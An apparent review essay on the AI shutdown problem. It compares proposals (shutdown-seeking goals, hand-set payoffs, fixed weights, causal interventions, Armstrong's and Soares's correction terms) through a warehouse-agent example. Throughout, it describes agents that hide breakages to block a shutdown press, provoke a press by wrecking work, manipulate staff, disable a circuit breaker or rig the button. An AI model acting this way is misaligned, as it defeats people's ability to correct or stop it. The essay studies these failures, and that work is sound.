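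Goldstein and Robinson claim that this has several advantages, the first being that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. A developer might define shutdown as computing use below some threshold, and train the agent by giving it a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button. They recognise that the agent might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disable the shutdown mechanism so that it could keep pressing. As a possible remedy, they mention work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, in which an agent whose rewards are always negative seeks shutdown.

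Other work suggests that shutdown is harder to specify than this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that learns to value the steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself, and so may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them. A threshold on the agent's own computing use also doesn't cover any subagents it has left running. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) suggests counting a shutdown as safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents, but notes that this may be hard to measure in practice.

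The second advantage concerns what Goldstein and Robinson call "entrenchment". Suppose an agent gets utility only for having made at least a thousand paperclips and is never completely certain that it has. It can always raise the probability a little by counting again or making more, and may use more and more resources doing so. An agent that has shut down can't keep making sure that it has. Shutdown is also hard to be wrong about, since an agent that is still thinking can tell that it hasn't shut down.

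Any entrenchment would therefore have to come before the shutdown attempt. An agent might try to disempower people first if it feared that a failed attempt would leave it no further chance. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be riskier for the agent than trying to shut down, because people might stop it. They are less confident about an agent that wants only a temporary shutdown, because it might set up defences to protect itself while it is off. Commenters on an earlier draft of their paper raised the concern that an agent seeking permanent shutdown might also disempower humanity, to make sure that nobody ever turned it back on.

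Goldstein and Robinson think the biggest advantage may be that the goal works as a tripwire. An agent that learns to hack opens the safe and turns itself off, which removes the threat and alerts the developers. They accept that this doesn't help against an agent that has a different goal and behaves well only during testing, or against one whose goal later changes.

### Would a shutdown-seeking agent do harm first?

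In their draft, Goldstein and Robinson answered the worry about manipulation by saying that if the agent succeeds, it only shuts down, and people can start again with another one. This misses the danger Soares and colleagues describe, in which the agent first does harm to get the button pressed. One commenter on the draft argued that for most of the difficult tasks people want done, failing catastrophically would be a much easier route to shutdown than succeeding. The commenter added that such an agent would have a reason to do a lot of harm instead of a little, since more harm makes a shutdown more likely.

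Goldstein and Robinson answer the worry at greater length in the published paper. They present it as a possible dilemma in which the agent is either unsafe because it manipulates people or useless because they keep having to turn it off. They treat this as part of the general problem of designing the environment well. In their example, an agent meant to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones to get itself turned off. The developers shut it down and change the next version so that misbehaving yields less utility than doing the work.

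One way to do this is a "slow shutdown", which cuts the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to hasten the end. Suppose the warehouse agent is shut down 99% of the time if it displays the breakages and 95% of the time if it packs, so it displays them. If the staff respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown worth only 50 points, displaying the breakages is worth 49.5 and packing is worth 95. A related idea in the draft was to have separate buttons for a "happy" and a "sad" shutdown, and to threaten agents that misbehave with the sad one.

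This works if the first provocation is mild and people recognise it as one. Disturbing pictures meet both conditions, but an agent that can do serious damage might start by doing it, and then there may be no safe second attempt. One reply to the commenter was that people should commit to shutting the agent down at the first plausible threat, so that it has no need to do anything worse. But then a threat becomes the easiest way to get shut down, and the agent has little reason to work. The commenter also compared it with an agent that threatens people to get staples. That agent would get fewer staples if it were shut down, so it has a reason not to make threats, but shutdown is exactly what a shutdown-seeking agent wants.

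Goldstein and Robinson say the objection is decisive only if someone shows that no effective unfriendly environment is possible. This puts too much of the burden on critics, because a developer who wants to use such an agent needs some assurance that a particular environment works, and the lack of an impossibility proof doesn't provide it. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development and giving deployed agents other goals. Users would then face no provocation, but the deployed agents would also lack a tripwire.

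A more recent proposal tries to give the agent a way to reach the button before it is able to manipulate people. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that restrict what a program can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak. A button outside the inner sandbox quickly turns the agent off. Developers design the inner sandbox so that any dangerous ability also provides a way out. If they fear that the agent will learn to manipulate people, they can include puzzles about what other people are thinking, and make them easier to solve than real people are to manipulate. An agent that can't get out works on a secondary task.

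Conitzer sets out conditions under which developers following this scheme would never create a dangerous agent:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some strictly lower set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an agent with abilities between the two before they try anything stronger.
- That agent escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger agents.

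Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong, and worries that developers would respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the agent went back to work. The first condition is also hard to meet when the agent can provoke people into shutting it down, because alarming people can take very little ability. The warehouse agent only has to leave broken goods where the staff will see them. An agent too limited to solve any of the puzzles could still do that, and would have a reason to if the staff responded by turning it off.

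A shutdown-seeking agent meets the first two of the five requirements, at least if it wants a permanent shutdown, but by design it does not meet the third. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build helpers that also seek shutdown, since it would worry about unsafe helpers for the same reasons that people do. A commenter replied that the agent would need to control its helpers only until somebody turned it off, and would have no reason to care what they did afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson also accept that the agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, and so may not be especially corrigible.

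Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an agent indifferent to its button would have no such motive to manipulate people, and call this the main advantage of the approach that Soares and colleagues developed. But they think that training an agent to have the precise balance between U_N and shutdown that indifference requires would be considerably harder than rewarding one for shutting down.

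## Choosing the shutdown payoff by hand

The warehouse agent works openly if its shutdown payoff is between 77.5 and 102.5. Soares and colleagues suggest a particular value, which is the most U_N the agent could get if nobody pressed the button:

c = the maximum, over all first actions a1 and second actions a2, of U_N(a1, not pressed, a2).

This is equation 10 in their paper. It makes the same utility available whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent gains nothing by steering towards either outcome. In the warehouse, the best day without a press is worth 100 points, so the designer sets c to 100. At that payoff, working openly is worth 100, hiding the breakages 91 and displaying them 99, so the agent works openly.

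The same reasoning applies to any set of first actions. Let M be the maximum. The expected utility of a first action is a weighted average of v_N and M, and v_N is never more than M, so the average can't be more than M either. An action with v_N equal to M is worth exactly M, whatever it does to the chance of a press. Any other action falls short of M by

P(not pressed ; a1) × (M − v_N(a1)).

The agent therefore never does better by giving up U_N to change the odds. It may still manipulate people if that is the best way to do its job, as it was for the agent that packed faster while the staff were at lunch.

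### How exact the payoff has to be

The designer has some room for error because the agent loses crates when it tampers. The thresholds from the two theorems show how this room shrinks as that loss gets smaller, if the odds of a press stay the same.

| U_N lost by tampering | Lowest safe payoff | Highest safe payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.5 | 102.5 |
| 1 | 97.75 | 100.25 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

If tampering loses the agent k points, the range runs from 100 − 2.25k to 100 + 0.25k. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that a payoff close to the maximum may be good enough if tampering loses the agent a lot, but that it has to get closer as the loss shrinks. A payoff that works for a clumsy agent may therefore fail for one that has learned to mislead the staff without losing any time.

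In Thornley's model, the agent never has to give anything up to tamper with the shutdown button. As Thorstad restates the theorem, the agent will reliably cause or prevent a press if it has any preference between what it expects after a press and what it expects without one.

When tampering doesn't itself reduce utility and c is exactly 100, all three warehouse actions are worth 100, so the agent has no incentive either to tamper or to refrain. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that if designers keep an agent indifferent, its choice will often be undefined. Designers could tell it to follow people's instructions whenever two options tie. But Carey objects that the agent would then defer to people whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

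Holtman tried setting the payoff by hand in the simulated car factory, where the agent can lobby for an earlier or later press of the shutdown button. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5 points in half-point steps. The agent lobbied for a later press at 1.5 points or less and for an earlier one at 2.5 or more. It did not lobby at 2 points, which is also what a petrol car earns before the press. The agent gives up one car in ten when it lobbies, so there is probably a small range around 2 where it would not lobby, but these steps are too coarse to show it.

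### Ruining the work to get a press

Even at c = 100, the agent loses very little by taking some very destructive actions. Soares and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their formula for the shortfall, which multiplies the loss of U_N by the chance that nobody presses the button. The agent therefore loses almost nothing from an action that makes a press almost certain, however badly the action damages the work.

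Wrecking the day's stock leaves v_N at 0 and the chance of a press at 99%, so it is now worth 99. That is only 1 point less than working openly and 8 points more than hiding the breakages. If wrecking the stock raises the chance of a press to 99.9%, it is worth 99.9. If it makes a press certain, it is worth 100, and the agent is indifferent between wrecking the stock and doing its job.

An agent that maximizes exactly will still work openly unless the press is certain, but a real agent may not maximize exactly. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares notes that an agent may not have time to evaluate every action, so a realistic one looks for an action with a relatively high score. Such an agent might well settle for 99 when the best available score is 100.

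Small errors in c matter for the same reason. An action that makes a press certain is worth c, however much normal utility it loses. Working openly is worth 50 + 0.5c, so making the press certain is better whenever c is above 100. A large loss of normal utility therefore protects against a slightly high c only if the agent can't make a press nearly certain, and an agent that can reach its own button usually can.

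A cautious designer might respond by choosing a low shutdown payoff. At c = 90, working openly is worth 95, while hiding the breakages, displaying them, and making a press certain are each worth 90. Working openly is now better by 5 points. But if the agent finds a way to hide the breakages that loses only 1 point, hiding them is worth 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 90 = 98.1, and the agent blocks the press.

Carey gives an example in which a trivial change to the agent's options has a large effect on people. The agent learns what people value from their instructions, but there is a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error. In a state where people can shut it down, the agent gets as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. If avoiding that state would slightly reduce its expected reward, the faulty agent doesn't avoid it, and people can shut it down and secure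 an expected value of 0.9. If avoiding the state would slightly increase its expected reward, perhaps because it can reuse the button's hardware, the faulty agent avoids it. The expected value for people is then negative whatever instructions they give. Carey also tries a large fixed reward for shutting down, but then even the agent with the correct reward function shuts down, and people get nothing from it.

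### Matching expectations instead of top scores

If a designer gives the two functions the same maximum score, the agent can still have a reason to seek or prevent a button press. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk by Yudkowsky, uses the example of a robot that fills a cauldron. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the robot scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. If somebody does, it scores 1 for suspending itself and 0 for anything else. Suspending itself is probably easier than making sure the cauldron stays full. If the robot expects to succeed 99% of the time at suspending itself and 95% of the time at keeping the cauldron full, its expected score is 0.99 with a press and 0.95 without, so it has a reason to get the button pressed. If suspension looked less likely to succeed than keeping the cauldron full, the robot would have a reason to prevent a press.

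The designer could make the same mistake in the warehouse. Working openly earns 120 points when deliveries are full and 80 when they are thin, which averages to 100. If the designer sets c to 120, the best score the agent could get, working openly is worth 110, hiding the breakages 93 and displaying them 117, so the agent displays them to get the button pressed.

This issue doesn't arise for Equation 10, because its simple model has only two observations, pressed and not pressed. The agent's two actions therefore determine how much U_N it gets if the button isn't pressed. If other things are uncertain, the designer has to match c to the highest expected U_N.

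### Why a constant does not stay right

That expectation changes as the agent learns more. Suppose the warehouse agent finds out whether deliveries are full or thin before its first action, and that tampering always loses the agent 10 points. On a full day, working openly has a v_N of 120, and the safe payoffs range from 97.5 to 122.5. On a thin day, working openly has a v_N of 80, and the safe payoffs range from 57.5 to 82.5. The two ranges don't overlap, so no constant is safe on both days. With c fixed at 100, the agent works openly on full days. On thin days it displays the breakages, because that is worth 97 and working openly is worth only 90.

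Larger changes have larger effects. Suppose a fire destroys some of the stock before the agent starts, cutting v_N to 60 for working openly and 50 for the alternatives, or a large new order instead raises v_N to 300 and 290 respectively. The table gives the expected utilities, with c still at 100.

| Situation | Working openly | Blocking | Provoking | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 100 | 91 | 99 | Working openly |
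| After the fire | 80 | 55 | 95 | Provoking |
| After the new order | 200 | 271 | 119 | Blocking |

The agent's prospects have changed by more than the safe range allows, while c and the effect of each action on the chance of a press have stayed the same.

Soares and colleagues make the same point with a lottery. An agent may start out indifferent between working and shutting down, but if it wins the lottery, it expects much more U_N and has an incentive to prevent its shutdown. If it suffers a loss, it has an incentive to get its shutdown button pressed. The first case is more worrying for a designer who distrusts U_N. An agent that gains a lot of money, or discovers a much more powerful way to pursue its task, can do more damage if the task is wrongly specified, and it has more reason to resist the button.

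Programmers sometimes set such a payoff without meaning to. *DERAIL* (2020) describes a common error in imitation learning, where programs learn from demonstrations: many implementations give a value of zero to any state that ends an episode. This biases the program towards prolonging the episode if it has learned positive rewards for the other states, and towards ending it if it has learned negative ones. The paper's benchmark tests for this with two tasks in which an agent can either move between two states until time runs out or finish early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards finishing early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, so a designer who ran only the −1 task could mistake the bias for skill.

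Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a similar result for an idealized agent that knows the true probabilities of everything in its environment. In their model, the probabilities of the agent's next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. The agent then behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, even though nobody wrote that zero into its goal. It avoids actions that lead to certain death if its rewards are never negative, and takes them if its rewards are always negative. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward can therefore make the agent seek death, because the payoff for death stays at zero.

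A designer could avoid these problems by accurately predicting the expected U_N, but Soares and colleagues point out that it may not be known when the agent is built. According to Arbital, designers can't foresee the best policies the agent will be able to find, so they can't scale the two functions to make the best policy under each equally attractive. Prediction is hardest for the agents that most need a shutdown button, because people who build an agent to find methods they haven't thought of can't predict how much those methods will achieve.

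Armstrong's 2010 report had already rejected setting the values equal by hand. In its example, a person with a detonator guards an AI. Armstrong observes that the easiest way to make the AI indifferent to the explosives would be to give being blown up the same utility as successfully turning against people. But the designers would have to know exactly what utility the AI assigns to turning against people, and if they did, they would simply set it to zero or minus infinity. This argument is weaker for the warehouse, where a designer could learn from the records that a good day is worth 100 points and still not know that the agent breaks goods to achieve it. The designer would still want a button, because knowing the total doesn't reveal the mistake in U_N. The difficulty in the warehouse is that the total keeps changing.

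The staff could also revise c themselves as circumstances changed. Holtman warns that if people choose the payoff only when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby them. The warehouse agent would do better if the staff overestimated what a shutdown should be worth, so it could exaggerate its prospects to them.

Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent may need to be indifferent to whether the button is pressed throughout its operation, so the shutdown payoff would have to change as the agent's prospects change. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that designers don't have to work out the right balance beforehand, because they can program the agent to calculate it when the button is pressed. The 2015 paper does this by adding a correction term to U_S that depends on the agent's first action.

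## Fixing the weights instead of the payoff

A hand-set shutdown payoff goes wrong because the agent multiplies it by a probability that its own actions can change. The designer could instead take the real probability out of the calculation, which Arbital calls "naive utility mixing". Until it observes a press, the agent scores each first action as

0.75 × E[U_N given a1 and no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S given a1 and a press],

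where E stands for a conditional expectation. The weights stay at 0.75 and 0.25 whether the real chance of a press is 1% or 99%, so the agent acts as if that chance were always 25%. Unlike the plain sum that ignores the button, this fixed-weight mixture counts U_N only in the cases without a press and U_S only in the cases with one. Once the agent observes a press, it maximizes U_S.

### What the agent stops paying for

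Suppose a shutdown is worth only 1 point. Under the switched combination, the warehouse agent would then have a strong reason to block the button. Under fixed weights, working openly scores 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 75.25. Hiding the breakages cuts the chance of a press to 10%, and displaying them raises it to 90%, but both score 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 1 = 67.75. The agent loses 7.5 points by tampering and gains nothing from changing the odds. Raising the shutdown payoff to 1,000 would add the same amount to all three scores.

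The designer therefore no longer has to predict how well the agent will do. After the fire that cut v_N to 60, working openly scores 45.25 and tampering scores 37.75. After the large new order, they score 225.25 and 217.75. With a hand-set payoff of 100, wrecking the day's stock scored only 1 point less than working openly. It now scores 0.25.

The agent also has some reason to keep shutdown working. If it can raise U_S from 0 to 100 by giving up 1 point of U_N, it loses 0.75 and gains 25. Under the switched combination, the agent left the stop signal out of its packing robots when a press was only 1% likely. Under fixed weights, including the signal scores 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 100 = 96.25 and leaving it out scores 75, no matter how unlikely a press is.

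The designer's choice of weights and scale still determines how much U_N the agent will give up for a working shutdown. With these weights, the agent gives up at most 33 points of U_N to raise U_S from 0 to 100. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives up at most about 1 point. If the designer keeps the original weights but divides U_S by 100, the agent gives up at most a third of a point. A badly scaled U_S no longer makes the agent tamper with the odds, but it can still make the agent neglect its robots' stop signal.

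### The asteroid

The agent has no incentive to make a press more or less likely, but it does have an incentive to control the circumstances in which a press happens. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of striking Earth. Let U_N be 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, and let a shutdown still be worth 1. If the button press is independent of the asteroid, the expected U_N without a press is 1, which adds 0.75 to the score.

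Now suppose the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. Whenever the button isn't pressed, the asteroid has missed, so the expected U_N without a press is now 100, which adds 75 to the score.

The agent's commitment doesn't change the asteroid's chance of hitting. It only moves the strikes into the cases where the button is pressed, where U_S ignores them, and this raises the real chance of a press to 99%. Arbital calls the button an "outcome pump" because the agent acts as if its commitment had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. The agent could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

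The agent would give up almost 99 of its 100 points of U_N to be able to make this commitment. It would also neglect the asteroid. Building a rocket that cuts the chance of a strike from 99% to 50% would raise the U_N part of the score to 37.5, half of what the agent gets by rigging the button. Once it has rigged the button, the rocket adds nothing, because the asteroid already misses in every case that counts.

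### Why its plans and choices conflict

To write the fixed-weight score as an ordinary expected utility, we would have to multiply U_N by 0.75 and divide it by the chance of no press. After the agent rigs the button, that chance is 1%, so U_N is multiplied by 75 in each outcome without a press. Under an ordinary utility function, the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how probable the agent's action made it.

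Arbital calls the rule an "ad-hoc hack" for this reason, and warns that it could interfere with how the agent learns from evidence or make its plans inconsistent over time. The warehouse gives an example of the second problem. Suppose the agent makes a plan before it knows whether deliveries will be full or thin, which again makes working openly worth 120 or 80. Always working openly scores 75.25. The alternative is to work openly on full days and display the breakages on thin ones. Most thin days then end in a press, so most of the cases without a press are full days, and the expected U_N in those cases is

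(0.25 × 120 + 0.05 × 70) / 0.3 ≈ 111.7.

This plan scores 84, so the agent prefers it. But once the agent learns that deliveries are thin, displaying the breakages scores 52.75 and working openly scores 60.25, so the agent abandons the plan.

An agent that foresees this change of course has a reason to commit itself in advance, perhaps by rewriting its code so that it must display the breakages on thin days. An expected-utility maximizer has no such conflict, because it values a plan at the probability-weighted average of what the plan will be worth after each possible piece of news.

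### A newer rule that ignores the odds

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a related rule for an agent that people might shut down at any of several times. Developers would train the agent to have no preference between running for longer and running for less time. Given some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent then satisfies Neutrality+, which means it adds up its expected utilities given each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. The agent acts as if it can't affect when people shut it down, though it may know that it can.

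Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, you are better off having kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. One of Thornley's own examples has the same structure. An agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. Either way, it earns another $100 if it avoids early shutdown. Honest work brings in $100 on average and stealing $3, but stealing earns $1 more whether or not shutdown comes early, so the agent steals. The fixed-weight warehouse agent would likewise choose any action that packs one more crate, even if the action made a press almost certain.

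Thornley accepts this drawback but replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down, so they can retrain it not to steal. That answer works only if people can accept whatever the agent did before they stopped it. Thornley also denies that the agent is reasoning badly. A tax-dodger would rather pay the tax and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, whereas this agent has no preference between a long honest run and a short dishonest one. This defends the agent's rationality, but Thorstad is also concerned about what people lose. In a simple game, an agent collects coins and can press a button to get more time. Agents trained to be neutral choose at random between a short game and a long one, even if the long game offers far more coins.

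Neutrality+ also rewards some commitments like the one in the asteroid example. Thornley describes an agent that may get a chance to earn an extra $3, though people will probably shut it down before it can. In advance, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only if the chance comes up. This raises the agent's average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33 when shutdown comes late and leaves them at $2 when it comes early, so the agent builds the robot.

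He expects this to cause little trouble in practice. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it. If a commitment is worth its cost, the agent makes it in the cheapest way available, which is likely to be one that people notice. He also considers the most rewarding commitment fairly benign, since it is usually to shut down at once after all but the very best news. The asteroid example casts doubt on the first and last of these replies. The agent there would spend almost any amount on a commitment, and it would turn itself off in the cases where people most needed its help.

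### Matching the weight to the action

A weight of 0.25 also has no connection to how likely a press is. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests using the probability of a press if the agent followed some other policy, chosen in advance. A commenter objected that this could be very misleading. If the other policy is to act randomly, and people never bother to stop an agent that does, the actual agent will be confident that nobody will press the button and won't spend anything on checking it. Another commenter pointed out that the agent could still exploit a lottery ticket by arranging for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses.

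According to Arbital, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed using the real probability of a press, given the action that the agent ends up choosing. In the simplified version that Arbital presents first, a candidate action is stable if no other action would score higher with the probability of a press held at the value the candidate produces. The agent may choose any stable action.

This works for the three warehouse actions. With the chance held at the 50% that working openly produces, and a shutdown worth 1, working openly scores 50.5 and tampering scores 45.5, so working openly is stable. Hiding the breakages is unstable because, with the chance held at the 10% it produces, hiding them scores 81.1 but working openly would score 90.1.

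In the asteroid example, Arbital suggests there may be no stable action. Suppose the chance of a press is first fixed at 10%. The agent does best to press if and only if the asteroid strikes, because it then acts as if a strike were only 10% likely. But this raises the real chance of a press to 99%. If the chance is then fixed at 99%, the agent does better to press if and only if the asteroid misses, because it then acts as if a strike were only 1% likely. That lowers the real chance of a press to 1%, which makes the first plan look better again.

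This cycle occurs only if a strike is bad under both U_S and U_N. If U_S ignores the asteroid, as in the earlier calculation, the best action with the chance held at 99% is still to press if and only if the asteroid strikes. The rule then has a solution, but it is the behaviour the designer was trying to prevent.

### Treating the press as an outside intervention

Olah and Taylor's full proposal also changes what "given no press" means. Normally, learning that nobody pressed the button gives the agent evidence about earlier events. In the full proposal, the agent instead imagines an outside intervention that sets the button and leaves earlier events unchanged. Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do() in his theory of causation. Under this rule, an agent gains nothing by wiring the button to the asteroid, since the asteroid still has a 99% chance of striking when the intervention holds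 the button unpressed.

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Olah and Taylor show that their rule always has a solution if the agent may choose at random between actions. Their example is a game with four actions:

| Action | Does it lead to a press? | Utility with the button held unpressed | Utility with the button held pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
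| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and with no press it would have done better to make paperclips. If it makes paperclips, people press the button, and with a press it would have done better to shut down. The only solution is to choose between these two actions with equal probability, so that a press is 50% likely and each action scores 5.

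The agent then leaves the button alone, but it never gets the 5 points. It makes paperclips exactly when people will press the button and shuts down when they won't, so its real utility is always 0. In a longer version of the game, people press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. A commenter on the post calculated that the agent would score about 5.6 by its own rule but get only about 1.1 on average.

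Arbital suggests that under the full proposal the agent can no longer take account of real connections between the press and other events, and so may treat the actual world as extremely unlikely. Another commenter on Olah and Taylor's post gives a simple case. The agent sees a fair coin land and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then the button is pressed if the coin came up heads. A paperclip is worth 2 points if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 1 if it isn't. The agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 1.5 points. But it treats the press as coming from outside, so it learns nothing about the press from the coin and always makes a paperclip, for an average of 1. Similarly, an agent that saw people coming to turn it off would not start winding down its work.

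A follow-up post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, goes back to constant weights but keeps the outside intervention. The rule becomes an ordinary utility function if we imagine a hidden mechanism that very rarely jams the button and, equally rarely, presses it by itself. The agent gets utility only in these cases, U_N if the mechanism jams the button and U_S if it presses it. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to do so. But it does benefit from gathering resources and putting off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed.

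The post identifies two failures. One is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose the warehouse staff push the button on half of all days, and somebody offers the agent a bet that applies only if the button registers no press. The agent wins 20 points if the staff pushed the button anyway and loses 10 if they didn't. It considers only the case where the mechanism has jammed the button. The staff still push the button half the time in that case, so the agent expects to gain 5 points. But a working button registers every push, so the agent loses 10 points whenever the bet applies.

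The other failure is more dangerous. If the staff push the button and the agent keeps packing, they will cut its power. The agent cares about U_N only when the mechanism has jammed the button, so it has a reason to prepare for a power cut. If a power cut would reduce v_N from 100 to 0, the expected U_N is 50. Giving up 10 points to disable the circuit breaker raises the expected U_N to 90, so the agent disables the breaker and leaves the button alone. In the post's version, people resort to bombs, and the agent manipulates them beforehand so that they won't. Telling people not to try anything else if the button fails would remove the incentive, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic.

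A commenter on *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* later proposed "causal utility mixing", which also combines constant weights with an outside intervention. The commenter reported that it handled the asteroid and every other counterexample they had seen. But its formula is essentially the one in the follow-up post, so the bad bets and the disabled circuit breaker are problems for it too. The follow-up post attributes both failures to the agent's disregard for almost everything that is likely to happen, and leaves open whether any form of indifference can avoid this.

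## Compensating the agent for being shut down

Fixed weights stop the agent from tampering with the odds that the shutdown button is pressed by making it ignore those odds. The designer could instead keep the agent's real probabilities and adjust the shutdown payoff so that it always equals what the agent would expect to get without a shutdown. A constant payoff would stop matching that value as the agent's prospects change, so the payoff has to come from the agent's own calculations.

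### Indifference to a chance event

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) recounts how the idea arose. An AI that knows about its off button would take control of the button before doing anything suspicious, so some people suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press it. Armstrong objected that "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that false beliefs could have unpredictable and dangerous effects in a very capable system. Armstrong decided to change the AI's values instead of its beliefs.

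In this setup, the button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a chance event either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designer has to define only this event for the AI, and can make blocking so unlikely that the button almost always works. The designer then changes the utility function so that the AI values both outcomes equally.

Armstrong's 2010 report gives the formula. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the chance event, and divide them into those where the signal gets through and those where it doesn't. Let m1 be the average utility of the worlds where it gets through and m0 the average utility of the others, weighting each world by its probability. The new utility function leaves the blocked worlds as they were. In each of the others, it changes the utility from u to

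u − m1 + m0.

Suppose the signal gets through in two equally likely worlds, worth 2 and 6, and the blocked worlds average 100. The formula adds 96 to both values, making them 98 and 102, which also average 100. The second world is still 4 points better than the first, so the AI's preferences after the signal gets through stay the same. Before the chance event, however, the AI has nothing to gain from the signal getting through or being blocked. Armstrong proves that its decisions up to that point don't depend on how likely the signal is to get through.

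The designer must be able to edit the utility function but doesn't have to understand it. Suppose a person with a detonator guards an AI that is indifferent to the explosion. If the AI ever turns against people, it will probably do so without seizing the explosives first, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

Armstrong recommends using something like a quantum measurement for the chance event, partly so that the AI can't learn the result in advance. If it knew that the signal would certainly get through, m0 would be an average over impossible worlds, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. Armstrong also expects a self-improving AI to replace one indifferent utility function with another, but warns that nothing guarantees this. The AI might, for instance, put a higher value on turning against people in worlds where the chance event never happens.

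### The correction term

Soares and colleagues apply the same kind of shift to the button press itself, without the wire or the chance event. They start from the switched combination and add a correction term, f, to the shutdown utility:

- U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o shows no press
- U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if o shows a press

The correction depends on the agent's first action:

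f(a1) = E[U_N given no press ; a1] − E[U_S given a press ; a1].

The first part is a bonus equal to the U_N the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second part is a penalty equal to the U_S the agent expects after a press, so the agent has no reason to cause one.

Suppose a shutdown gives the warehouse agent 50 points of U_S. If the agent works openly, f is 100 − 50 = 50, and a shutdown is worth 50 + 50 = 100, the same as a day's packing. If it hides or displays the breakages, f is 90 − 50 = 40, and a shutdown is worth 90.

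The agent would tamper if the designer left out either the bonus or the penalty. With only the bonus, a shutdown is worth 150 after working openly and 140 after tampering. Displaying the breakages is then worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 140 = 135, compared with 125 for working openly, so the agent provokes a press. With only the penalty, a shutdown is always worth 0. Hiding the breakages is then worth 81, compared with 50 for working openly, so the agent blocks the press.

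The correction also solves the problem of scale. If the designer doubles U_S, the penalty doubles too, and a shutdown after working openly is still worth 100. If somebody resets the crate counter and every U_N rises by 100, the bonus also rises by 100, so all three actions gain the same amount and stay in the same order.

The definition of f is not circular, even though calculating f requires knowing what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, and U contains f. The value of f depends only on the first action, so it adds the same amount to every option for the second action. With f at 50, shutting down is worth 100 and continuing to pack is worth 50, so the gap between them is the same as under U_S alone. We can therefore find the best second action from U_S if there is a press and from U_N if there isn't, and then calculate f.

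The same argument proves Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper, that after a press the agent chooses its second action exactly as a U_S-maximizer would. The compensated combination therefore meets the requirement to shut down when told. In a model with more than three steps, f needs a separate bonus and penalty for every possible history of actions and observations.

### What a first action is worth

The expected utility of a first action is now

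P(not pressed ; a1) × E[U_N given no press ; a1] + P(pressed ; a1) × (E[U_S given a press ; a1] + f(a1)).

If we replace f with its definition, the two U_S terms in the last bracket cancel and leave E[U_N given no press ; a1]. Both probabilities now multiply the same quantity. Since they add up to 1, the whole expression equals

E[U_N given no press ; a1].

This is v_N(a1), now averaged over everything that might happen without a press. It contains neither the chance of a press nor the value of a shutdown. The table shows the value of each of the three warehouse actions in the situations where the constant payoff of 100 failed.

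| Situation | Working openly | Blocking | Provoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| After the fire | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| After the new order | 300 | 290 | 290 |

The agent works openly every time. Wrecking the day's stock is now worth 0. Under the constant payoff, it was worth only 1 point less than working openly.

By Theorem 4, the agent prefers whichever of any two first actions has the higher v_N, so it won't give up any v_N to change the odds of a press. By Theorem 5, it chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximizer would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. If nobody does press it, the agent goes on to maximize U_N. In this sense, it also meets the requirement to maximize U_N when the button isn't pressed.

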